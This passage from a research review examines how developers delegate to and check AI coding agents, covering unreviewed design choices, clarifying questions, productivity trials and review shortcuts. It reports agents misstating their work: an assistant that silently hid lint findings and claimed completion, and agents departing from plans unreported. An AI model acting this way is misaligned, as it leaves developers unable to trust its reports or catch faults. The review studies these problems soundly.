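The sample was also small, and more than half the participants were students. The people who built Aporia ran the sessions and filled in the grids. Participants worked for less than half an hour on a system that wasn't theirs, and a developer who has maintained a product for years would presumably need fewer reminders about who uses it. Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that the approach suits bug fixes or other well-defined work, and many participants said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits.

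Questions can also steer people's decisions. One participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code already had one. The limit may have been the right choice, but it came from the existing code as much as from the programmer's own judgment.

### Choices about architecture

Aporia handles only decisions that a test can check, such as who may see a review. It doesn't cover architecture, the large-scale structure of a system, including its frameworks and databases and how its parts depend on each other. Architectural choices are hard to reverse, and users never see them directly.

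In *Architecture Without Architects*, a position paper, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that agents now make many architectural decisions that almost nobody reviews as such. After surveying six tools, they describe five ways in which this happens:

- Different models tend to structure code differently, so switching models can change the design.
- An agent that splits a job among several sub-agents also tends to fix where one part of the program ends and the next begins.
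- Without instructions, an agent falls back on whatever was common in its training data.
- A template, or an agent that generates a whole project at once, settles the framework, database and login system together.
- The tool's method of connecting to outside services becomes the product's method too.

When developers leave design decisions to an agent, it picks a database in seconds, along with making the other design decisions, and usually leaves no record of its reasons. A team choosing the database itself might once have argued for days, and would remember afterwards why it made its choice. Leaving these decisions to an agent has been called "vibe architecting".

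Konrad and colleagues offer an illustration of this, though not proof. They had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. The first asked for a bot that answers product questions from a list, and produced 141 lines of code in two files. The second asked for replies in a fixed, validated format, and produced 472 lines. The third asked for a bot with tools to search a knowledge base, look up accounts and call in a human, and produced 827 lines and a database. Much of the extra code does what the later prompts requested, although the paper describes all three as the same task in different words. The choices no prompt mentioned, such as using SQLite as the database or the fallback for when a reply fails validation, are better examples of decisions left to the agent.

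Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, tested the idea under tighter control. An agent made the same 60 changes, one after another, to a web application for a veterinary clinic, and only its instructions varied. Some runs got just the change request. Others also got an automated quality check, the formula that would score the code's structure, or a paragraph asking for well-structured code. Each combination ran ten times. In the version built with Spring, a widely used framework, these instructions barely changed how complex the finished code was, but they substantially changed whether that complexity was concentrated in a few large pieces or spread across many small ones. The agent got each rule right in over 99% of checks, so a developer testing the new rule would have seen no difference.

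A second version, built with Sagenschneider's own framework, OfficeFloor, hardly changed in response to the same instructions. That version also came with a guide telling the agent how to structure the code, so either the framework or the guide could be the reason. The results show that a developer who gives no instruction about structure still gets a particular structure, which a sentence or two in the prompt could have changed. They don't show that leaving the structure to the agent does harm, because code with its complexity concentrated in fewer places was slightly easier to understand and less work to change over the 60 requests.

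Teams can write such instructions into a context file, but the file may not match the code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules from public projects about which parts of a program may depend on which. The existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when teams wrote them down, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Teams often write down the architecture they want rather than the one they have. An agent that finds code breaking a rule has to choose which to follow, which is another decision that nobody deliberately delegated. Context files were much more reliable about where things are, with real errors in only about 2% of the file and folder names they gave.

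Sometimes the agent also designs something nobody needed. In Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift*, a designer of developer tools describes asking an assistant for a simple lint rule, an automatic check that flags a certain pattern in code, with broad detection. The assistant built an elaborate filter around the rule that silently hid some of the findings, then reported that it was done. The designer found out only by noticing an unfamiliar name as the code scrolled past. This is one person's account, and such accounts come only from people who noticed the problem, so it can't show how often this happens.

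*Context Before Code* (2026), a report on building two systems largely by prompting, describes how vague prompts often produced code that worked in isolation but left out something the wider system needed. The developers then had to make the structural decisions themselves.

### When agents ask and when they guess

An agent could avoid many of these problems by asking the user questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do this. They took 500 real bug reports and feature requests and had a language model remove most of the detail. Another model, which had the full version, played the user. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions told them to. When the researchers made questions compulsory, the agents solved up to 74% more tasks than when they worked from the vague version alone. When asking was optional, most models struggled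 to tell vague requests from complete ones.

The problem persisted in newer, stronger models. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They planted three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous requirement or two conflicting instructions, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. When given all the information, the models completed at least two thirds of the software tasks. When they had to work out what to ask, the best completed only about one in ten. The models resolved between 24% and 36% of the gaps.

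The completion rate is low partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing, and missing a single one normally meant failing the task. In real requests, a sensible default is often good enough. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a better guide to everyday work, and it suggests that agents went ahead without finding out most of what they didn't know. The researchers also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for well-aimed questions, after which it asked better ones and completed more tasks.

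Agents that ask do far better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client for as long as it liked but then had to build the software without further help. For two of the weaker models, the researchers also tried the same tasks with no questions and with complete requirements:

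| Share of tasks completed | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the value of asking, because a program had to pass every test, and the tests expected particular inputs and outputs that the agent often couldn't know without asking. A human client might have accepted a different format. The gap between the last two columns is more interesting, because it shows how much the agents failed to find out even with unlimited questions. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking. Depending on the model, agents also later misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify the requirements, so their results show how well agents ask but not whether they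 would choose to ask on their own.

Agents can be slow to ask for help even when they are plainly stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable tasks and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run, the agent gathered enough evidence to show that it needed help, but in 34.0% of runs it carried on until it had used up its budget. Adding a dedicated tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%. An open design decision is a harder case because it doesn't stop the agent from working, and the code runs whichever option the agent picks.

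In everyday use, Claude Code stops to consult users. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped, and the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other AI developers to do the same with their models, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product settings such as auto mode can make Claude ask less often, so the number of questions a user sees depends on the product as well as the model.

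### Interruption and rework

More than half of the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and one complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". But each question interrupts the developer, who has to remember what the task was about and think about the answer. If the developer is away, the agent has to wait until they return.

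A rough calculation shows when a question is worth asking. If an answer takes the developer three minutes and a wrong guess would take an hour to fix, asking saves time on average when the guess has more than a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. Asking about the order of columns in an exported file never saves time, because someone can fix a wrong order in a minute. Asking who may export the customer list is nearly always worthwhile, because rework cannot recover the list once a salesperson has left with it.

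This calculation holds only if somebody notices the wrong guess. If nobody does, there is no rework, and the guess seems harmless until it causes trouble. An agent trained or judged on whether developers accept its work would therefore have too little reason to ask about the decisions that developers are likely to miss.

The number and timing of questions also matter. In early trials of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed people and too few left them with nothing to do, so Kasibatla and colleagues settled on five. Early questions are the easiest to act on. In the freelance conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. But an agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't encountered. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read only the description of a database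 task, it uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. It seems sensible for an agent to read the code before asking questions, ask most of them together before it starts editing, and stop again later only for something important.

Teams can also list in advance the kinds of choice that an agent must refer to a person. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) suggests this because people may overlook the ethical side of a decision when the agent picks a default and the diff shows only code. The suggestion comes from philosophical work on AI agents, and nobody has yet tested it with software teams. It would work only for choices that the agent recognises as belonging on the list. An agent can easily recognise a choice about who may see customer data in a request about permissions, but less easily in a request for an export button.

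Instead of asking, the agent can go ahead and state its assumptions. Wu's AssumptionMiner lists them alongside the code and links each one to the lines that depend on it. In a login example, the developer sees that the system stores passwords with MD5 and changes that entry to a stronger method, and the tool rewrites only the affected lines. The developer doesn't have to answer questions beforehand and can react to the model's choices instead of imagining them in advance. Revisions that affect other parts of the program still cause difficulties.

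Such a list is useful only if it is reasonably complete and somebody reads it. The best openly available models scored 0.66 at naming the same decisions as a reference list, where 1 means finding every decision and inventing none. A developer who relied on that list would miss some of the choices in the code while believing they had seen them all. The list also arrives with the finished work, when the easiest thing to do is again to accept the work. Developers can leave the list unread, as they can a plan, whereas a question holds up the work until someone answers it, even if they say yes without thinking.

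## Why developers delegate and why checking falls off

Some developers accept an agent's work without ever intending to read it, as Karpathy openly did with his weekend projects. Others intend to check it but don't. Most of the Microsoft developers wanted final approval over AI's work, but half of the agent users in a later survey admitted to approving code they didn't fully understand. So people's reasons for delegating work differ from their reasons for failing to check it, although some motives for delegating also make checking harder.

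### What developers hope to gain

In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 Reddit and LinkedIn discussions of vibe coding and interviewed 11 people who had tried it. Many people wanted to save time, and one claimed to have built fairly complex software in a quarter of the usual time. Others wanted to avoid tedious details or languages they didn't want to learn. One, who loathed JavaScript, had to build a timer app with a JavaScript framework. A machine learning engineer let Claude make the first attempt at almost every test because they weren't fluent in the testing framework. People also vibe coded prototypes and small tools for themselves. One had five such tools running on their computer, none fit to release.

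Enjoyment mattered too. Many people described flow, a state of absorption in which work feels effortless and time passes unnoticed. A programmer with 46 years' experience said vibe coding had brought back the joy of programming, which he had lost to chores such as updating outside libraries. Another interviewee found it "sort of intoxicating" to leave design decisions to the agent, because programming normally requires so many.

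Pimenova and colleagues deliberately didn't count how often each motive came up, so their study shows the range of motives but not which are most common. They collected the posts in May 2025, when vibe coding was new and attracted both enthusiasts and harsh critics.

Pressure from employers and colleagues is harder to document, partly because it affects what people will say in public. Posts on LinkedIn, where people use their real names and may be seen by their employers, were more positive about vibe coding than posts on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms. This suggests that some developers feel they should look enthusiastic, but it doesn't show that anyone made them use an agent. Social pressure can also make developers uncomfortable about relying on AI. One Reddit commenter who turned to AI whenever they got stuck felt like a fraud when people admired their coding.

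### Whether delegation saves time

Developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

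That slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were much weaker than current models, and they knew their large, complicated projects unusually well. But their misjudgment still matters, because they had done the work themselves and got even the direction of the effect wrong. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing output. Some said that using AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

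METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this time AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. They were probably also too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes doing the same with important or daunting tasks.

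Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 6% speedup across all tasks in the second experiment, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR's other estimates from 2026 are much larger, but the evidence behind them is weaker. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought the value of their work had risen less, by a median factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the wording of the question. This may be partly because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a nonessential dashboard. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.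 A separate analysis by METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in seven employees' Claude Code sessions would have taken by hand. It estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a rough upper limit.

Gains also change quickly as models improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI. Overall, the evidence suggests that current agents save time on many tasks, but developers' own impressions of how much are unreliable.

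### Why developers keep some work

The vibe coders whom Pimenova and colleagues studied often avoided using AI for passwords, personal data and safety-critical systems. Some also avoided it for specialised work, including one whose company relied on private code libraries that the models had not been trained on. Others worried that junior programmers would not learn the basics. The agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed also gave more practical reasons for not delegating, such as being able to do the job faster themselves.

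METR's first trial suggests that this can be a good reason. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best, and they said it lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. Such developers have less to gain from an agent but are well placed to notice its mistakes. A developer working in an unfamiliar language may save far more time but is less able to judge the code.

### How attention changes during a task

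Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use a coding agent called Cline. The engineers had between less than one and more than ten years of experience. Each asked Cline for the same script, which would find an Excel file containing a sheet named "dashboard" and copy its data into a new workbook. Cline wrote a plan, then wrote and ran the code once the engineer was satisfied with the plan. The engineers had no time limit. Afterwards, they answered questions about the work without access to it.

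The four engineers were most engaged during planning. Three looked through the files before prompting Cline and then read the conversation and plan carefully, while the fourth skimmed to save time. Once Cline began working, two looked around the room until it produced results or asked a question. The most experienced engineer responded to the output with "I'm not reading all of that". At the end, the engineers paid more attention to whether they had the right Excel file than to the code. The most experienced one noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave Cline clearer instructions until the output was right. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

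Catalan and colleagues conclude that engineers begin with the easiest check that could confirm the task is done, and look deeper only if it fails. That fits what they saw, but they watched only four people do one small task that someone else had chosen. Nobody did the task without an agent, so attention might have faded without one too. A careful reviewer also has no particular reason to remember how many functions a script has.

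The engineers' focus on the plan is encouraging, but a developer who has stopped paying attention by the time the code arrives is unlikely to notice design decisions that the plan left out.

### Effort, interest and where people look

Many vibe coders say that working with AI takes less mental effort. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Eleven students each did two 20-minute programming sessions, one with Copilot Chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, and one with an agent in the code editor Cursor, which edited the files itself. Each student worked on their own project in one session and an unfamiliar web application in the other.

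Students' cognitive load, a measure of mental effort, was somewhat higher with the agent than with Copilot Chat, especially when they wrote prompts or checked the running application. The researchers also compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain as a sign of whether students felt drawn towards the work. With the agent, this measure stayed close to neutral even on the students' own projects. With Copilot Chat, it tended towards engagement on their own projects and moved in both directions on the unfamiliar application.

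Schutz and colleagues call the neutral readings "interest atrophy", although they compared two tools and didn't measure interest falling over time. Their EEG evidence is also limited. The headset failed to record a usable signal in two sessions, which left readings from only three students who had used the agent on their own project. Each student used the two tools on different projects, so comparing the tools on the same kind of project means comparing different students. The researchers didn't test the EEG results statistically. The study gives reason to doubt that agents make programming less demanding, but it doesn't establish that they make it more demanding.

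The study has stronger evidence about what students looked at. They read the code in about a third of the intervals between prompts with the agent, compared with about two thirds with Copilot Chat. They looked at the running application in 83% of intervals with the agent, compared with 47% with Copilot Chat. So the students did check the agent's work, but mostly by looking at the running application rather than the code.

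*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift among 76 people, most recruited from university courses. Participants had 25 minutes for a programming task, then watched a recording of themselves and labelled what they had been doing in each period. Those who used AI spent fewer periods reading and understanding, and more running code and evaluating suggestions. They rated the task as slightly more mentally demanding than those who worked without it did, but much less frustrating. The lower frustration may help explain why people describe working with AI as easier even when it doesn't reduce their mental load.

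The comparison is loose because only 14 people worked without AI, and they had rarely or never used it for programming. Of the 62 AI users, 32 finished every part of their task, but only 10 of those got every part right. Finishing was therefore a poor sign that the work was correct, though some of the other 22 may have known about their errors and run out of time.

### Explanations for the decline in checking

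One explanation is that a run of successes makes people less watchful, as older research on automation complacency would predict. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more approval prompts. That could be because the earlier prompts had been harmless or because answering dozens of prompts is tiring, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. In METR's first trial, the tools were unreliable, which gave developers good reason to keep checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Developers probably check less as agents improve. But the engineers using Cline lost interest within a single task, so a long run of successes on that task can't be the reason. Earlier successes may have played a part, since the engineers already knew the tool and one said he trusted it.

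Agents may also produce more than anyone can read. One vibe coder complained that 400 lines of code had grown to 3,000, which neither they nor the AI could read any more. Volume probably discourages people from reading, but checking hasn't generally collapsed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The longer reviews could just mean that changes sat waiting, but the extra comments and revisions suggest that reviewers were still finding things to object to. These figures cover only formal review, though, and a developer may read less of their own agent's work because they expect a colleague to read it later.

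The EEG study gives more direct evidence that people read less code when they don't make the changes themselves. The same students read the code about half as often when the agent did the editing. Owning the project made little difference: they read the code in 29% of intervals on their own projects and 34% on the unfamiliar application. The drop may have more to do with how the tools work than with feeling distant from the code. Copilot Chat users see the code because they have to apply the changes, whereas an agent lets them go straight to the result.

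Developers also say they check less when little is at stake. Pimenova and colleagues found that people trusted AI more with weekend projects than with sensitive data. This is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly and act on that judgment. However, in Wu and colleagues' survey of 11 development activities, the kind of activity explained very little of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents. Low stakes may also account for some of the inattention in laboratory studies, where participants don't have to use or maintain the software afterwards.

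Sometimes people lack the knowledge to judge the code in front of them. They may still read every line of an unfamiliar language and miss the mistake, but they get less out of reading, so running the program becomes the obvious alternative. The students who had used the agent on the unfamiliar application reported more trust in AI than the others, even though they hadn't performed measurably better. The comparison was between five people and six, so it is only weak evidence.

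The reasons developers delegate can also discourage them from checking, because checking requires the work they wanted to avoid. People who vibe code to stay in flow don't want to stop and read a long diff, and one complained that constantly reviewing code left them more tired at the end of the day. Some ask the AI to review its own work instead, which keeps things moving, but it's unclear how many mistakes it will catch. A developer who uses an agent to avoid learning JavaScript would have to learn some to check the result properly.

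### When checking less makes sense

Checking less can be a reasonable choice rather than a lapse in discipline, because a developer's attention is limited and reading one diff leaves less time for others. Suppose that reading a diff takes 20 minutes and catches half of all serious faults, and that a missed fault takes ten hours to fix. Reading then saves time on average only if more than about one diff in 15 has a serious fault. If a better agent reduces that share from one in ten to one in 20, the developer saves time on average by no longer reading the diffs.

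Starting with the easiest check can also be efficient. If the Excel file is wrong, the engineer knows that something needs fixing without reading the code. A developer can use the time this saves to look closely at a permission check or a database change.

But this works only if the easy check would reveal the fault, and the effects of many design decisions, such as who else can download an exported file, don't show on screen in ordinary use.

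The calculation also depends on knowing how often the agent makes serious mistakes. A developer who stops reading the code misses most of the evidence of mistakes, and may assume there are no problems because none are visible. Developers' impressions can be unreliable. In METR's first trial, even those who had worked closely with AI misjudged its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Occasionally reading a randomly chosen diff in full would give a better estimate than a general feeling that things are going well.

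Developers also don't always suffer the consequences of a mistake. Skipping a check can save a developer 20 minutes, but if the missed mistake exposes a customer list, it harms the company and the people on the list. A developer who considers only their own time will check too little, and an employer who rewards them mainly for finishing features will make this worse.

Finally, the stakes can rise after the developer has decided not to check. Several vibe coders warned against turning a prototype into a product without proper engineering. Leaving the code unread may have been reasonable while the prototype held made-up data and had one user. Once customers use it, the same code protects their records, and the developer may no longer remember which parts nobody read.

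## How developers review agent-written code and what they miss

Developers who do check an agent's work often judge the code by something easier to read, such as the plan, the test results or a summary. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they check agents' work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week.

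### Four forms of oversight

The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight: control set in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards.

Before giving an agent a task, developers can limit what it can do through its settings and standing instructions about the project. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another thought the instruction file was the most important asset he had. Others hardly changed the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

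In joint planning, developers draft a plan with the agent, then question and revise it. Some write the central piece of code themselves to show what they want. They also split large tasks into small ones, so that each change affects few files and they can test it separately. One developer had learned not to let agents plan alone, because an agent would decide an important technical question one way and then, hours later, decide it differently elsewhere in the project.

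Most interviewees never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. The researchers suggest that there was little to watch, because developers working on production software usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less. Developers may have started monitoring more as agents have taken on longer tasks. In Wu and colleagues' survey a year later, more than half of the agent users said they watched the output.

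Interviewees talked most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. They read diffs, ran tests, tried out the software and sometimes had another model review the code. How closely they checked the code depended on what they were building. One developer read and approved every line that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

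Reviewing was hard partly because the developers hadn't written the code. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out how the code was organised. When an agent fixed one problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

### Four shortcuts in review

Interviewees coped by taking four shortcuts. They treated the plan as an accurate account of the finished work, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

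A developer who checks the plan instead of the code assumes that the agent followed the plan and that the plan covered everything important. One interviewee looked at the plan and the agent's final result, but didn't care what it did in between. Another wrote a series of documents, from product requirements down to individual tasks, so that the model could "blindly follow" the last one. Checking the plan is reasonable when the plan is specific and the developer compares the result with it. It fails when the agent departs from the plan without reporting it. Misreporting was a common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) mentions earlier reports of descriptions that didn't match the code changes. Checking the plan also fails when the plan is incomplete and the agent follows it exactly. In the export example, comparing the diff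 with the plan would reveal an unplanned library, but not that the plan should have included deleting the saved files.

Relying on tests saves time because test results are much shorter than code. One developer agreed on a set of tests with the agent, had it run them, and reviewed the results instead of the code. Several interviewees recognised that this works to the extent that the tests cover what the software has to do. One of them argued that developers could stop reading code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured what the product's designers wanted.

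Tests are much weaker evidence that code is correct when a model writes them from that code. If the code handles a case wrongly, the tests may treat the wrong result as the expected one. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of the field, describes a related problem with tools that discard any generated test the current code fails. This removes bad tests but can also remove a good test that has just found a fault.

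Many developers don't rely on formal tests. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 73% said they checked AI-generated code by running it and looking at the output. Only 27% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, and 21% had a colleague review the code.

Developers who skim agent-written code can spot some serious problems, but they can miss a fault as small as one wrong character in a comparison. One interviewee did spot checks to make sure the agent hadn't overlooked important files, and another looked at the name and inputs of each new function and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. Developers also skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries, and one had the agent draw diagrams of how data moved through a large change. These aids can save a lot of reading, but they may leave out a fault or repeat the misunderstanding that caused it.

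People who skim code seem to accept more of it on appearance. In Latif and colleagues' survey, those who read generated code less carefully were much more likely to say they accepted code because it "looks right". In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded how students used code completion and found a similar pattern. Students who accepted suggestions more often did worse on questions that checked whether they were paying attention, while those who spent longer on each suggestion did better. Neither study shows that slowing down would improve a particular person's judgment, because careful people may differ in other ways.

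Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects assumes that it is more reliable there than the developer, which is often true, and a developer with no knowledge of a library may have little choice. Trust is safest when mistakes would do little harm or would be obvious in use. One interviewee released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month before. He had read every line and the code "looked legit", but he admitted that he was no judge of Go. He couldn't assess anything specific to the language, such as whether the code would fail under heavy use.

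A confident answer from the agent doesn't replace that knowledge. Several engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of security awareness, brought up confident but wrong output without being asked, and one had seen an assistant describe parts of his project that didn't exist. As another safeguard, one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is useful only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes. In a small test described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), five separate AI reviews of a faulty function all raised the same irrelevant concern and concluded that the function was correct.

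Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow everything, so developers settle for good-enough supervision. The researchers initially disagreed about whether to see the shortcuts as risky or as ways of coping, and resolved this by returning to the developers' reasons. They don't endorse every shortcut, and they invite debate about which ones are worth keeping.

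The defence persuasively explains why developers work this way. An employer that wants every line read has to allow time for it, and few employers would then gain much from using an agent. But developers' need for shortcuts doesn't show that these shortcuts catch enough mistakes. The interviews can't show that either, because developers can't report the faults they missed.

### An experiment with silent defects

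Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what people miss by giving them code with known faults. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted output without checking it closely. People checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task mattered little or when the AI had been doing well. Some knew they were checking less, and one said the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only later, including one who began checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviewees could also interact with the AI a lot without evaluating its output. One described long exchanges in which the user's replies amounted to "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever hadn't worked.

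In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect (a fault that passes the checks provided) for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The visible failures were hard to overlook because the code did something like return an empty list, the checks failed, and a message explained the problem.

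Participants had to use the agent, and their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality, and showed them how their solutions had performed after the first round.

One task was to work out how much each member of a club owed, given a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code treated refunds like cancellations, so it ignored them instead of subtracting them. Suppose a participant tests it with these amounts:

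| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test exposes the fault. The cancellation test is sensible because it checks a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it. After running the refund test, the participant still has to notice that $40 is wrong, correct the code and check it again. They could also find the fault by reading the code that handles refunds.

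The researchers followed the 71 silent-defect cases for which they had a result through the same steps:

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
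| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without going through all the earlier steps. Overall, they fixed 39% of the silent defects.

In 29 of the 43 unresolved cases, participants did not go beyond required or general checks. In six of these they relied on the required checks alone, and in the other 23 they did only general checking, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" the code. In the remaining 14 cases, they tested for a plausible but different problem (five cases), misread evidence that exposed the defect (five), or recognised the defect but failed to fix it (four).

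Participants described both general checks and a check aimed at a specific requirement. One person ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. A third noticed that the supplied example never tested the requirement to ignore capital letters, and found the fault by trying it.

Participants fixed more defects in the second round, although they were no more likely to do extra checking. They mainly became better at recognising defects, and this improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. The improvement may partly reflect participants' suspicion of the experiment. After seeing a poor result from the first round, one participant decided there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

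### Confidence, skill and alertness

Participants were usually confident in solutions that still contained a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such cases (79%). In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 for solutions with an unresolved defect and 4.30 for solutions where the participant had fixed it, a difference too small to be a useful warning. Seeing their first-round results didn't make participants significantly less confident in the second round.

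Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They weren't typing for about 62% of the time on successful tasks, compared with 43% on unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer would probably learn very little about the quality of supervision by counting prompts or keystrokes.

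Programming skill seemed to help. Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers is a concern because agents let beginners produce code they can't evaluate, and the less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

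A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. That would fit older research on automation complacency. But the second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks in the two groups weren't all the same. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. The result is worth testing again with more people, but it is too weak to show how long alertness lasts.

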